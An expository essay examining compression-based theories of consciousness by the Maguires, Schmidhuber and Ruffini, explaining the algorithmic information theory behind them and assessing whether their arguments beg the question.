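# Compression-based theories of consciousness and the charge that they beg the question

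## What does it mean to say that consciousness is compression?

Compression theories of consciousness hold that conscious experience is a form of data compression or results from it. Compressing data means using its regularities to describe it in fewer symbols, as a computer does when it shrinks a file. Phil and Rebecca Maguire, a computer scientist and a psychologist in Ireland, state the idea most plainly in *Consciousness is Data Compression* (2010), which proposes that what people call experience is equivalent to the compression that their brains carry out. Although "compression" has an exact mathematical meaning, "consciousness" has several looser ones, and much of the dispute over these theories depends on which of them a theorist has in mind.

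### Experience and the hard problem

Philosophers use "phenomenal consciousness" to mean experience, in the sense that there is something it is like to have it. A doctor who asks whether a patient is conscious may want to know only whether the patient is awake and responds to questions. The phrase "something it is like" goes back to Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). Bats find their way by sonar, and a zoologist can learn everything about the shrieks and echoes without forming any conception of what perceiving by sonar is like for the bat. If there is something it is like for the bat, then the bat is conscious, whatever else may be true of it.

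In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) separated the "easy" problems of consciousness from what he named the hard problem. The easy problems ask how a system does something, such as discriminate between stimuli, report on its own states, or integrate information. Solving them may take a century or two, but the form of the answer is clear, since a mechanism that performs the function explains the function. The hard problem is why any of this processing is accompanied by experience at all. Chalmers compared it with the gene. Someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but still asks how DNA is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". It is not a similar mistake to accept a full account of how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports, and still ask why its owner feels anything.

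This matters for compression theories because compressing looks like one more thing that a system does, and Chalmers already counts integrating information among the easy problems. He was criticising a related theory at the time, in which Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that neural oscillations at 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness, partly because the oscillations might bind together separate information about one object, such as its colour and shape. Chalmers replied that they had assumed a connection between binding and experience, and so could not explain it.

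Not everyone thinks that a hard problem exists. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) conceded that he could not prove it, and reported that by two or three to one, people in informal surveys thought there was something further to explain. Those who think there is nothing further to explain will find a compression theory much easier to accept, because for them a good enough account of what the brain does is all that is needed.

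### Accompanying, requiring and being

Three different claims hide behind the loose statement that consciousness "has to do with" compression.

The weakest reading is that more compression tends to go with more consciousness. Measurements can support this. *Understanding Consciousness as Data Compression* (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2016) cites an experiment in which researchers stimulated the cortex with magnetic pulses and ran a compression program on the recorded responses. They could distinguish waking from sleep and anaesthesia by the size of the compressed data. But even a perfect correlation would not show whether compression produces consciousness or some third thing produces both.

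A stronger claim is that compression is necessary for consciousness, as oxygen is for an ordinary fire. One conscious being that compresses nothing would refute this claim, but a file-compression program that feels nothing would not, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient.

The strongest claim is that consciousness and compression are identical. The Maguires call this the compression conjecture and insist that "no meaningful distinction can be drawn between the two concepts". The conjecture rules out both experience without compression and compression without experience, so an unfeeling file compressor counts as a counterexample. A theorist can avoid the counterexample by identifying consciousness with only a certain kind of compression, but then has to say which kind and why.

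If consciousness and compression are identical, nobody needs to explain why they always occur together, just as nobody needs to explain why water accompanies H2O. But Nagel warned against taking much comfort from the word "is". People who hear that X is Y usually know roughly how it could be true, because they have a background theory that shows how both names could refer to the same thing. An early Greek philosopher who was told that matter is energy would have heard a true sentence without any idea how it could be true. Nagel thought we were in the same position with the claim that mental events are physical events. "Consciousness is compression" is a more specific claim of that sort, and it needs the same kind of background theory.

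### Lossless and lossy compression

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, illustrate compression with a weather log. The log marks each hour R for rain or D for dry, so a day takes 24 symbols. Then somebody notices that a cold front brings a six-hour band of rain. Now the log need only record the hour the band began and any exceptions to the rule. Anyone can rebuild the original 24 letters exactly from this record, so the compression is lossless. Leaving out the exceptions makes the log shorter still, but the compression is then lossy, because the log will sometimes show rain in an hour that was dry.

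The general form has two parts. Write L(M) for the length of the model (here, the rule about cold fronts) and L(D|M) for the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained in the data D. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D),

where L(D) is the length of the data written out raw. A lossless compressor keeps both parts, while a lossy one drops some or all of the leftovers.

Human memory seems thoroughly lossy, since people remember the gist of a conversation but lose the words. Maguire and colleagues argue that the mathematics of lossless compression is still relevant, because forgetting well requires first separating signal from noise, which is a task for lossless compression. This is a fair point about ideal compressors, but it does not establish that a brain that keeps only the gist ever carries out the lossless step.

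### How short can a description get?

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived separately at the same way of measuring the information in a single object. Their work founded algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

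K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

The complexity of a string is the length |p|, in bits, of the shortest program p that produces it on a universal computer U, which can run any program. Chaitin (2006), in *The Limits of Reason*, contrasts the digits of pi with a random number a million digits long. A short program can produce digits of pi indefinitely, so pi has little complexity. No program for the random number is shorter than one that contains all million digits and an instruction to print them.

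High complexity is therefore a mark of randomness, not of rich organisation. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) traces this point to Kolmogorov, who proposed a separate measure in 1973 to distinguish structure from noise. Television static scores very high on complexity, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a complexity score to measure the richness of experience.

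K(x) depends on the computer U used in its definition, since a different computer may need a shorter or longer program for the same string. But any universal computer can imitate any other if it is first given a translation program, so the two values of K(x) can differ by at most the length of a translator, which doesn't depend on x. This result, the invariance theorem, doesn't guarantee that the constant is small. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter a great deal for short ones, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out.

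A second problem is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) links this to the Berry paradox, the puzzle that "the smallest integer that no short phrase can define" is itself a short phrase. Suppose a program could compute K. Then a second program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity is over a billion bits. This second program needs only the K-program, the number one billion and a few lines of instructions, so it is less than a billion bits long. (If the K-program is too long for that, a larger number will do.) Yet it prints a string that, by the definition of K, no program of a billion bits or fewer can print. So the K-program cannot exist.

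We can still approach K from above by finding shorter and shorter programs for a string, but in general we can never be sure that the latest is the shortest, because some of the untried candidates may run forever and there is no general way to tell which. In practice, scientists run the string through an ordinary compression program and use the size of the output as an estimate, as Dingle, Novev and colleagues (2022) do for biological molecules in *Predicting phenotype transition probabilities via conditional algorithmic probability approximations*.

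### Eight numbers and two rules

Maguire and Maguire introduce their theory with a sequence and an invitation to understand it:

4, 6, 8, 12, 14, 18, 20, 24 ...

One rule for generating the numbers 4, 6, 8, 12, 14, 18, 20, 24 is to start at 4 and keep adding 2, but add 4 instead whenever the digits of the last number sum to 2, 5 or 8. Another is to add 1 to each odd prime. The two rules first differ at the ninth number, where the clumsier first rule gives 26 and the prime rule gives 30.

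The clumsy rule matches the primes exactly up to 23. Numbers whose digits sum to 2, 5 or 8 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and adding 4 to them skips every entry that would be one more than a multiple of 3. This is enough up to 23 because the only odd non-primes between 1 and 23 are 9, 15 and 21, all multiples of 3. The rule fails at 25, the first odd non-prime above 1 that 3 does not divide, where it wrongly gives 26 (25 plus 1) as an entry.

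Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which dates from 1964, gives a reason to trust the prime rule. In this theory, a universal computer runs a program chosen by coin flips, and a particular program n bits long comes up with probability 2 to the power of minus n. The weight of each possible continuation of the data is the total probability of the programs that output the data followed by that continuation, and short programs dominate this total. If the prime rule takes ten bits fewer than the digit rule, it carries 1,024 times the weight. This is a quantitative version of Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer the simpler explanation.

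The Maguires' conclusion that 30 "must be the better prediction" is too strong. Solomonoff's method keeps every program that fits, so 26 is unlikely but not excluded. The weights also depend on the choice of computer, which matters for a string as short as eight small numbers. (In English, the Maguires' own phrase "go through all odd prime numbers and add 1" is longer than the list it is supposed to compress, and it saves space only as the list grows.) On a machine with a built-in instruction for summing digits and none for testing divisibility, 26 could well get more weight than 30. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) grants that the differences between machines disappear as data accumulate, but notes that computable approximations to the method, which are all anyone can use, do not always converge in this way.

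Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest that Solomonoff has in effect solved the problem of formalising inductive inference. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts this and gives a short proof, following Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it.

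The link between prediction and compression does not depend on Solomonoff's ideal machine. An efficient code uses fewer bits for likely events than for unlikely ones. An event with probability one half takes one bit, and an event with probability 1 in 1,024 takes ten. A better predictor can therefore encode the data in fewer bits. The reverse also holds, and Queloz and Beckmann cite work that turned a standard file compressor into a crude predictor.

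### From understanding to experience

Chaitin extended the idea of compression to understanding. In his view, a scientific theory is a program that calculates the observations. In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, Chaitin (2005) credits Leibniz with seeing in 1686 that a law must be simpler than the facts it covers, because some law will fit any set of facts if it can be arbitrarily complicated. Chaitin sums this up as "comprehension is compression". Maguire and colleagues quote the slogan in reverse, as "compression is comprehension". Chaitin's argument supports the view that anyone who understands some facts has a short description of them, but it doesn't show that having a short description is enough for understanding.

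Queloz and Beckmann make this point using Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions. Johannes Kepler compressed them into three laws by finding regularities in the planets' motion. A stenographer could also compress them by rewriting the catalogue in shorthand, but would find regularities only in the notation and learn nothing about the planets. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding makes compression possible but is not the same thing. The Maguires partly agree. They deny that ordinary file compressors understand text, arguing that such programs pick up only trivial repetitions, but they treat understanding as a matter of how deep the compression goes.

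Suppose Chaitin's slogan is right as it stands. A person who spots the odd primes has compressed the sequence, understands it and expects 30. This describes only what the person can do. A small program that searched through candidate rules and printed 30 would do the same, and the mathematics doesn't settle whether that program experiences anything. Maguire and Maguire connect understanding to experience by proposing that consciousness is the particular form of understanding that the brain provides. That proposal needs a separate argument, which neither Solomonoff nor Chaitin supplies.

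The main theorists differ in how they connect consciousness to compression. The Maguires argue that the two are identical. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, holds in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that consciousness is a by-product of compression, which appears when an agent that compresses its own history forms and uses an internal symbol for itself. In Giulio Ruffini's Kolmogorov theory, the structure of experience comes from the compressive models that an agent runs. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory starts from integration instead, measured by how much more a system specifies as a whole than its parts do separately. *Is Consciousness Computable?* (2014), by Phil Maguire and colleagues, connects that idea to compression. The charge against all of these theories is that they beg the question, because at some step in explaining experience each relies on a premise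 that nobody would accept without already accepting the conclusion.

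## How do Maguire, Maguire and Schmidhuber get from compression to experience?

Maguire and Maguire start from evolution. They hold that a brain's only purpose is to produce behaviour that helps an organism reproduce, so natural selection should not have preserved features that do nothing for behaviour. This raises the question of why brains produce consciousness. The Maguires answer that organisms thrive by predicting, and that compression is the only systematic way to predict from past observations. Selection has therefore, they argue, made brains very good compressors. Since brains are also the only systems we know of that support consciousness, the Maguires infer "a rigorous link between consciousness and compression".

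This inference is weak as it stands. Brains also move limbs, regulate hormones and use about a fifth of the body's energy, and the same reasoning would link consciousness to each of these. The Maguires could answer that compression is the brain's main job, but experience could still come from something else the brain does. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the next step, which concerns the kind of compression that brains do.

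### One description for the whole body

An organism has to coordinate its legs, because one foot must stay on the ground while the other moves. The brain therefore compresses touch from every limb together with sight and sound.

Compressing data from different senses together saves space whenever the data share a pattern. Suppose a drummer plays 100 beats, and recording the time of each beat takes 10 bits. Separate records of the sights and sounds would take 2,000 bits. A joint record stores the times once, in 1,000 bits, and adds a short rule that each sound comes with a stroke of the stick. It is shorter because it describes the sights and sounds as one event, a person drumming.

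Maguire and Maguire extend the point to time. Someone who packs a lunchbox in the morning is cooperating with their hungry self a few hours later. The brain similarly stores memories because old data make it easier to find patterns in new data. The result is a form of understanding that covers the whole body and joins its past to its present. The Maguires propose that people use "consciousness" to mean the experience of this "unitary form of understanding". This is the first step in their argument that concerns experience as well as processing.

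The unity does not require a place in the brain where everything comes together, an idea the philosopher Daniel Dennett mocked as the "Cartesian theatre". According to the Maguires, the brain has to combine information only when the body acts, and then only the information relevant to the act. Processing can stay scattered the rest of the time. People never notice this, because whenever they do anything, including checking on their own experience, the brain pulls the relevant information together "just in time".

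### The self as a short description

The Maguires concede that this account seems incomplete, because one can imagine a machine that compresses a lot of past and present data without any awareness like ours. Their theory adds that the brain also compresses its observations of its own behaviour.

They start from how we understand other people. Suppose a colleague leaves parties early, lets the phone ring and eats lunch alone. An observer could memorise each fact, or could suppose that the colleague is shy, which accounts for all of them and predicts what will happen at the next party. Attributing a self with motives to someone compresses their behaviour. People also do this to themselves. Maguire and Maguire hold that what you consider the essence of you is a model that compresses your observations of your own past behaviour. They add that a system can model its own actions only if it identifies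 itself as separate from its surroundings, and conclude that self-compression entails self-awareness. To explain why holding such a model should feel like anything, they give the example of Amy, an assembly of neurons or logic gates that itself holds the hypothesis that it has feelings.

### Red, apples and television static

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of an apple or the ache of a tooth, "qualia" (singular "quale"). The Maguires hold that the "flavour" of a quale depends on the form of compression the brain carries out in response to a stimulus. A person who looks at a green apple finds what its shape has in common with round objects seen before, and what its colour has in common with green ones. In the Maguires' theory, relating the new to the old in this way is both the compression and the experience. Two people with different memories will find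 different patterns in the same apple, so their experiences will differ.

The Maguires also accept the converse, that a stimulus in which the brain finds no pattern "will not be experienced at all". Television static looks like a counterexample, because nobody can find a pattern in the individual dots, yet everybody sees the flicker. The Maguires could reply that viewers do find a coarser pattern, since they recognise static and can tell it from a blank screen. But this reply makes the claim very hard to refute, because any stimulus a person notices will resemble something in some respect.

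If a quale is a form of compression, then a book that completely described the compression would also completely describe the quale. But reading such a book about red would not make anyone see red. The Maguires explain that the reader would have to compress the data the way the original brain did, and that reading a description of a process doesn't usually make the process happen in the reader. This is a good explanation of why the reader lacks the experience if experience is compression, but it leaves open whether experience is compression.

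### Logical depth

If consciousness is compression, it should be possible to measure one by measuring the other. Maguire and Maguire propose to use logical depth, a quantity that the physicist Charles Bennett defined in 1988. Roughly, an object's logical depth is the time that a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. Because a slightly longer program may run much faster than the shortest one, a common version of the definition allows s bits of slack:

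depth(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }.

A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program can print it quickly. A record of a million coin flips is also shallow, because its shortest description is about as long as the record itself and the computer only has to copy it out. A table of eclipses for the next million years is deep. The laws of motion and the present positions of the planets can be written down briefly, but calculating the table from them takes a long time. Depth therefore avoids the problem with Kolmogorov complexity, which is highest for noise.

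The Maguires call the human brain the deepest of all known objects, because it embodies the work of billions of years of evolution and decades of thinking. But logical depth is an odd measure of consciousness. It does not track the amount of compression, which the Maguires say they want to measure. A string of a million zeros compresses almost to nothing, yet it is shallow. Depth also belongs to what a brain has stored, which it keeps during sleep, so by this measure a person in dreamless sleep would be about as conscious as the same person awake. At most, logical depth could measure a capacity for consciousness.

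No program can compute depth exactly, because its definition relies on K(x). The Maguires therefore suggest a practical test of intelligence. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the letters of an English text one at a time, and from their guesses he estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter. A computer as intelligent as a person should predict the text as well as people do. The Maguires prefer this to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, because a machine that can fool a judge still cannot predict a long text well by luck.

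Maguire and colleagues later gave figures for the test. At Shannon's rate, a person with enough time could compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to about 12 megabytes. The best program in 2009 had reached 15.9 megabytes, or about 1.3 bits per character. That is fairly close to the human estimate, although Maguire and colleagues write that computer programs struggle to find the meaning of a text. They could reply that compression gets harder near the limit, so the last fraction of a bit requires most of the understanding. If so, the score is a poor guide to how much a system understands, because a small difference in bits can reflect a large difference in understanding.

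### Could anyone check a theory of consciousness?

The 2010 paper also argues that nobody could ever validate a complete theory of consciousness. Suppose someone publishes a theory that identifies exactly which brain structures produce consciousness. Reviewers will want to apply it to their own brains and compare the result with their experience. Maguire and Maguire claim that to do this, the reviewers must be able to define their own consciousness, which, if consciousness is compression, means recognising any structure that carries out the same compression as they do.

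The Maguires turn this into the question of whether a program T could read any program x and print 1 if x behaves exactly as T does on every input, and 0 otherwise. If T exists, we can write a program A that begins by running T on A's own code. If T prints 1, A then gives the opposite of T's answer to every input, so A does not behave as T does and T was wrong. If T prints 0, A copies T's answer to every input, so A behaves exactly as T does and T was wrong again. Since T is wrong either way, no such program exists. This is a special case of a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. He proved that if a question about what programs compute has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no program can answer it correctly for every program.

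The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't support the conclusion about consciousness. Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right verdict on every possible program, whereas a reviewer needs a verdict on only one brain. Programmers can still prove that two particular programs always give the same output. The theorem also concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, which brains are not. And it is doubtful that reviewers have to define themselves before they can test a theory, since they can test a theory of pain by comparing its predictions with whether it hurts.

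The Maguires conclude from the argument that "we can never know who we really are". The same pessimism appears in their later work, which treats consciousness as something that resists objective description, though by then they had changed their view of what consciousness is.

### From a process to a point of view

Maguire, Mulhall and colleagues named this family of theories in their 2015 paper *Compressionism*. They present compressionism as a way to complete functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what a system does, not what it is made of. A functionalist can accept that a mind might run on circuits or gears, but still needs to know which function makes something a mind. Compressionists say that function is data compression.

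Maguire and his colleagues were particularly interested in how a brain made of separate parts could have a single experience. William James illustrated the difficulty in 1890 by imagining twelve men, each thinking of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However tightly the men stand together, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. The 2015 answer begins like the 2010 one, with the brain binding scattered data by finding the patterns they share. But Maguire and his colleagues then describe consciousness as "a heuristic that people adopt in modelling the behaviour of a system" rather than a tangible property. On this view, we attribute consciousness to a system when its compression is so sophisticated that we have to model it as one thing.

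The following year Maguire and colleagues linked this idea to what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Most people take this stance towards a cat sitting by its food bowl. Nobody needs it to predict a file compressor, whose steps are easy to reverse, or a simple robot, whose streams of information an engineer can separate and study one by one. Maguire and colleagues argue that human brains compress in ways too complex for whoever is predicting them to undo in practice, so the only way to predict people is to treat them as unified agents.

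The 2010 and 2016 theories therefore disagree about some cases, such as a visitor who can predict everything people do by tracking their neurons one at a time. If consciousness is compression, the visitor's skill makes no difference to whether we are conscious, because our brains still compress as much as before. But this visitor has no reason to regard us as conscious if consciousness is what observers attribute to a system they cannot take apart. Maguire and colleagues come close to accepting this. They write that if people's memories could be manipulated at will and in every detail, the human mind would be no different from an artificial smell detector, and we would no longer have a motive for taking the intentional stance. However, whether someone's toothache hurts should not depend on how easily surgeons can edit memories.

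The first theory is about the conscious system and the second is about its relation to observers, so they cannot both be complete accounts of consciousness. They overlap, in that Amy already attributed feelings to itself in 2010. In the later papers, however, attribution by others comes first, and the claims about the hard problem are more modest. A 2015 paper says compressionism does not eliminate the mystery and only helps to express it more systematically.

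They also see that attribution cannot fully explain consciousness, because we feel our own and do not merely ascribe it to others. So they bring back the self-model, but with a social origin. Imagine, they suggest, that you are on a desert island with one other person. To predict what she will do, you have to model her. But she is also modelling you and reacting to what she expects you to do, so you need a model of yourself too. The easiest way to do this is to treat both her and yourself as conscious agents. In the 2010 account, any organism had a reason to compress its own behaviour. By 2016 that reason depended on other people, and Maguire and colleagues say that someone who lived entirely alone in a simple environment would have no motive to maintain a self-model. If this account is correct, octopuses, which live mostly solitary lives, should have much less of a self than sheep.

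### Qualia as shared theories

The account of qualia also changed. In the 2010 account, a quale was the form that compression took in one person's brain. In 2016, Maguire and colleagues described qualia as theories that a particular community maintains because they help its members to compress, and so predict, what people do. They call this part of their work speculative.

Maguire, Maguire and Schmidhuber begin with the language of science, which has to work between people who never meet. Its units are based on things in which many people have looked for variation and found none, such as the speed of light in a vacuum. Science is therefore good at recording what everybody could agree on, but poor at recording what only members of a close community understand about each other. People who live together know what a friend means by saying that a room feels cold or that a remark stung, and use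 this to predict what the friend will do. Maguire and colleagues conclude that the felt side of red is the part of the experience that people can describe only within such a community. They think it seems to lie beyond objective description because scientific language is too weak to express it.

They infer from this that science should not be able to match human intuition at predicting what other people will do. A failure by science would not be strong evidence for their view, because the complexity of human behaviour might be enough to make it hard for scientists to predict. The bigger difficulty is that much experience seems to need no community. A newborn with colic has no shared theory of pain. Maguire and colleagues could say that the newborn feels pain in some thinner sense, but their proposal, unlike the 2010 theory, does not provide one.

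### Schmidhuber's two networks

Maguire and colleagues cite Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1990 design as a precedent for a system that plans with the help of a self-model. Schmidhuber (2015) explains in *On Learning to Think* that the design consisted of two recurrent neural networks. A neural network is a set of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. A recurrent one feeds its activity back into itself, so it keeps a trace of earlier inputs.

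One network, the controller, chose actions to collect as much reward as possible. The other, the world model, learned to predict the controller's next inputs, including its rewards, from past inputs and actions. Once the model could predict these, the controller could practise on it instead of in the real world. The controller sent its actions to the model, received the predicted results, and learned from them while the model stayed fixed. This greatly reduced the number of real-world trials needed. But the system could only simulate the future one step at a time. It lacked the abstract planning that lets a person arrange a holiday without imagining every footstep. In a very noisy world, the model also tended to learn only averages.

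Compression happens in the world model. In *Artificial Intelligence Gained Consciousness in 1991*, an interview with Carmichael, Schmidhuber gives the example of a video of 100 falling apples. The apples all fall in the same way, so a network that has learned how apples fall can predict most of the video and needs to store only its prediction errors.

### Reward for learning to compress

Schmidhuber next asked how to make such a system curious. In the 1990 version, the controller received a reward whenever the model predicted badly, on the assumption that the model would learn from its errors. But television static is unpredictable, so the controller could keep getting rewards forever by watching it. In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward so that it depended on how much the model improved.

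*Driven by Compression Progress* puts this in terms of code length. Let h be the agent's whole history of actions, observations and rewards, and let C(p, h) be the number of bits that the compressor p needs to encode it. When learning turns an old compressor into a new one, the simplest version of the reward is

reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Both compressors have to work on the same history. Otherwise a longer or harder stretch of experience could make a real improvement look like a loss. Some invented figures show how the rule works:

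| What the agent watches | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling apples, for the first time | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| The same apples, once it has learned how they fall | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Television static | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A dark room | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The agent loses interest in both the static and the dark room because it has nothing left to learn from them. Schmidhuber identifies interest with this rate of improvement and uses the idea to explain why a song grows dull after ten hearings, why jokes work and why physicists run experiments.

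He also considers a second score for compressors, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so that halving the time improves the score as much as shortening the program by one bit. Schmidhuber therefore counts running time against a compressor, whereas the Maguires consider an object deep because producing it takes a long calculation.

### A symbol for oneself

Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* devotes only two paragraphs to consciousness. An efficient compressor forms internal codes for whatever keeps recurring. It may form a prototype face, for example, so that it needs to record only how each new face differs from the prototype. The agent itself recurs in all of its data, so it would gain by forming a code for itself, which in a neural network would be a pattern of activity. Schmidhuber says we could call the agent self-aware or conscious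 whenever that pattern is active.

The explanation is appealingly simple, but it relies too much on the agent always being present in its data. A robot that never leaves the laboratory also has the floor in all its data, but a code for the floor would not make the robot conscious of itself. The agent differs from the floor because its decisions change what it observes. Schmidhuber later supplied this missing point in a July 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026). He describes an agent that stands in front of a mirror and soon finds that it can control and predict the figure it sees there, but not the person across the room.

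Schmidhuber's argument also shows only that a self-symbol would be useful, not that any particular network has one. He points out that predictive networks often form compact codes for recurring things, but the 2008 paper does not report finding a trained network with a code for its own agent.

Schmidhuber's theory differs from the compression conjecture in treating consciousness as a by-product of compression that comes and goes with the activity of the self-symbol. He suggests that an agent could partly improve its compressor during "sleep". If the self-symbol is inactive then, compression occurs without consciousness, which the 2010 conjecture rules out. His self-symbol also differs from the self-model that Maguire and colleagues describe in 2016, because an agent can form one without other people.

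### Conscious since 1991?

Schmidhuber told Carmichael in 2016 that "rudimentary, conscious learning systems" had existed for at least 25 years. He was referring to the two-network agents, and he admitted that they were much less impressive than people. By his count, the human cortex has about 100,000 billion connections, while the largest networks of the kind he used then had about a billion. He said computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, so the 100,000-fold gap would take about 25 years to close. When Carmichael asked whether the machines had qualia, Schmidhuber said he thought so, and pointed to how they learn to avoid signals from their pain sensors.

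Schmidhuber has also used the word "conscious" in describing another pair of networks, the chunker and the automatizer, which he built in 1991. The chunker worked on whatever the system could not yet predict. The automatizer learned to imitate the chunker's solutions, so that the system could carry them out without further effort. Researchers now call this kind of copying distillation, and akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, traces it to a technical report that Schmidhuber issued on 30 April 1991. In the 2026 interview Schmidhuber calls the chunker conscious and the automatizer subconscious. He compares them to a driver on a familiar route, who hardly notices the road and thinks about other things.

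The two uses of "conscious" do not always apply together. A driver on a familiar route may be planning the evening, with the self-symbol fully active, while the unconscious part of the mind drives the car. Someone absorbed in a difficult puzzle may lose all thought of self, although the puzzle is the kind of unsolved problem that should occupy the chunker. Schmidhuber presents an active self-symbol and an occupied chunker as aspects of consciousness, but does not say whether either alone would be enough.

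The familiar drive is also awkward for the compression conjecture, because the driver's brain has compressed the route extremely well and yet the driver barely experiences it. The Maguires could answer that consciousness goes with the activity of compressing, and that there is little left to compress on a road the driver knows by heart. That would bring them close to Schmidhuber, who is interested in the compressor's progress rather than the level it has reached. It would also be a further reason to give up logical depth as a measure, since the depth of the driver's brain does not fall during the drive.

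In the 2026 interview Schmidhuber still maintained that his early systems were conscious in a simple way. They had only a few hundred connections, he said, but the principles were the same as in the human brain. He did not extend the claim to large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. Such a model can speak persuasively about consciousness because it has processed the great deal that people have written about it. But he argued that a network that only predicts text has no reason to form a symbol for itself, because it lacks a controller that acts on the world, and so nothing in its data depends on what it does.

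## What does Ruffini's Kolmogorov theory explain, and what does it assume?

Giulio Ruffini, who models brains at Neuroelectrics in Barcelona, sets out to explain less than the Maguires or Schmidhuber. In *An algorithmic information theory of consciousness* (2017), his first full statement of Kolmogorov theory (KT), he takes it as an axiom that "there is consciousness" and asks what gives experience its structure. He answers that the structure comes from the compressive models that cognitive systems build and use.

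Ruffini calls the spatial, temporal and conceptual organisation of experience "structured experience". Someone who looks round a kitchen sees a table that stands in front of a window, was there a moment ago and is good for eating at, rather than patches of colour. A theory of this organisation could be right even if nobody solves the hard problem.

### An agent in the shower

KT is a theory about agents. Ruffini, Castaldo and colleagues (2024), in *The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry*, define an agent as an information-processing system that exchanges data with the world in both directions, builds and runs compressive models, and plans and acts to maximise an objective function. It has three main parts:

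- The modelling engine runs a program that predicts the agent's next data. Inside it, a comparator measures how far the data depart from the prediction, and an updater uses this error to improve the model.
- The objective function turns the state of the model into a single number, called valence, which is higher the better things are for the agent.
- The planning engine simulates what would follow from various actions and picks the one with the highest expected valence.

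Suppose a woman is taking a shower, and her modelling engine predicts that the water will stay at 38 degrees (the numbers here are invented). This model compresses the data because one number replaces thousands of readings from her skin. Then the water drops to 30 degrees. The comparator registers an error of 8 degrees, and the updater switches to the simplest model that fits the new data, which is that somebody in the house has turned on a tap. The objective function gives this situation a valence of −4. The planning engine simulates waiting (−4), getting out (−2) and turning the dial towards hot (+1), so she turns the dial.

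The loop then starts again. If the water warms up, the error shrinks and she keeps the model. If it stays cold, the comparator registers another error, and a failed boiler becomes the better explanation. She no longer expects +1 from turning the dial, so she gets out. She could not have been certain about the tap, because an agent has only limited data and computing power. In *Navigating Complexity* (2026), Ruffini traces probabilistic reasoning to these limits.

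Ruffini accounts for self-awareness by arguing that a system that acts on the world it senses will predict better if its model includes itself. For example, to predict that water will get warmer, a person needs a model that includes what her own hand has just done. Schmidhuber's argument for a self-symbol is very similar.

The objective function adds valence, or how good or bad an experience feels, which the other compression theories mostly leave out. Ruffini and colleagues define an emotion as a model together with its valence. "The boiler has failed" and "my friend is angry with me" may have equally low valence, but they are different emotions because the models differ. They define depression as persistently low valence, which could come from a mistaken model, a faulty objective function, poor planning or bad circumstances. Psychiatrists could find this classification useful even if KT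 is wrong about experience.

### Structure, breadth and realism

KT's central hypothesis is that an agent has structured experience to the extent that it has compressive, accurate and wide-ranging models for interacting with the world. On his website Kolmogorov Theory, Ruffini grades the richness of experience along three dimensions. Structure is how compressive the model is, breadth is how much of the agent's input and output the model accounts for, and realism is how well its predictions match the data. A model that predicts only the temperature of the shower has less breadth than one that also predicts the hiss of the water and the feel of the tiles.

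The theory would explain why people experience objects and events, since these are the units of a good compressive model. It would also explain why they can talk about their experience. A compressive model, unlike a full record of the senses, is short enough to store in memory and pass on to someone else.

The grades can also differ within a single experience. In the talk *The Algorithmic Weltanschauung* (2025), Ruffini describes a dream as a replay of the agent's models with only weak input from the senses. Its structure is high, but its "presence", the feeling of being in a real place, is low to moderate.

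A plain white room is harder for the hypothesis. A very short program predicts everything a person in the room sees, so the model is extremely compressive, covers all the visual input and matches it almost perfectly. By these three measures the person should have a rich visual experience, but it is hard to think of a poorer one. Ruffini could reply that richness depends on how much structure the model contains, since the 2024 paper also says that program length helps determine the structure of experience. But if two programs account for the same data, the longer one is less compressive. KT therefore needs to distinguish how much regularity there is to capture from how efficiently the agent captures it, which the word "compressive" does not do.

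### What makes a picture a picture of a cat?

If experience gets its structure from models, KT needs an account of structure in a model. *Structured Dynamics in the Algorithmic Agent* (Ruffini, Castaldo and Vohryzek, 2025) gives one in terms of symmetry. A symmetry is a change that leaves something the same, as rotating a circle preserves its shape. Likewise, a picture of a cat changes if the cat turns around or bends its legs, but it is still a picture of a cat.

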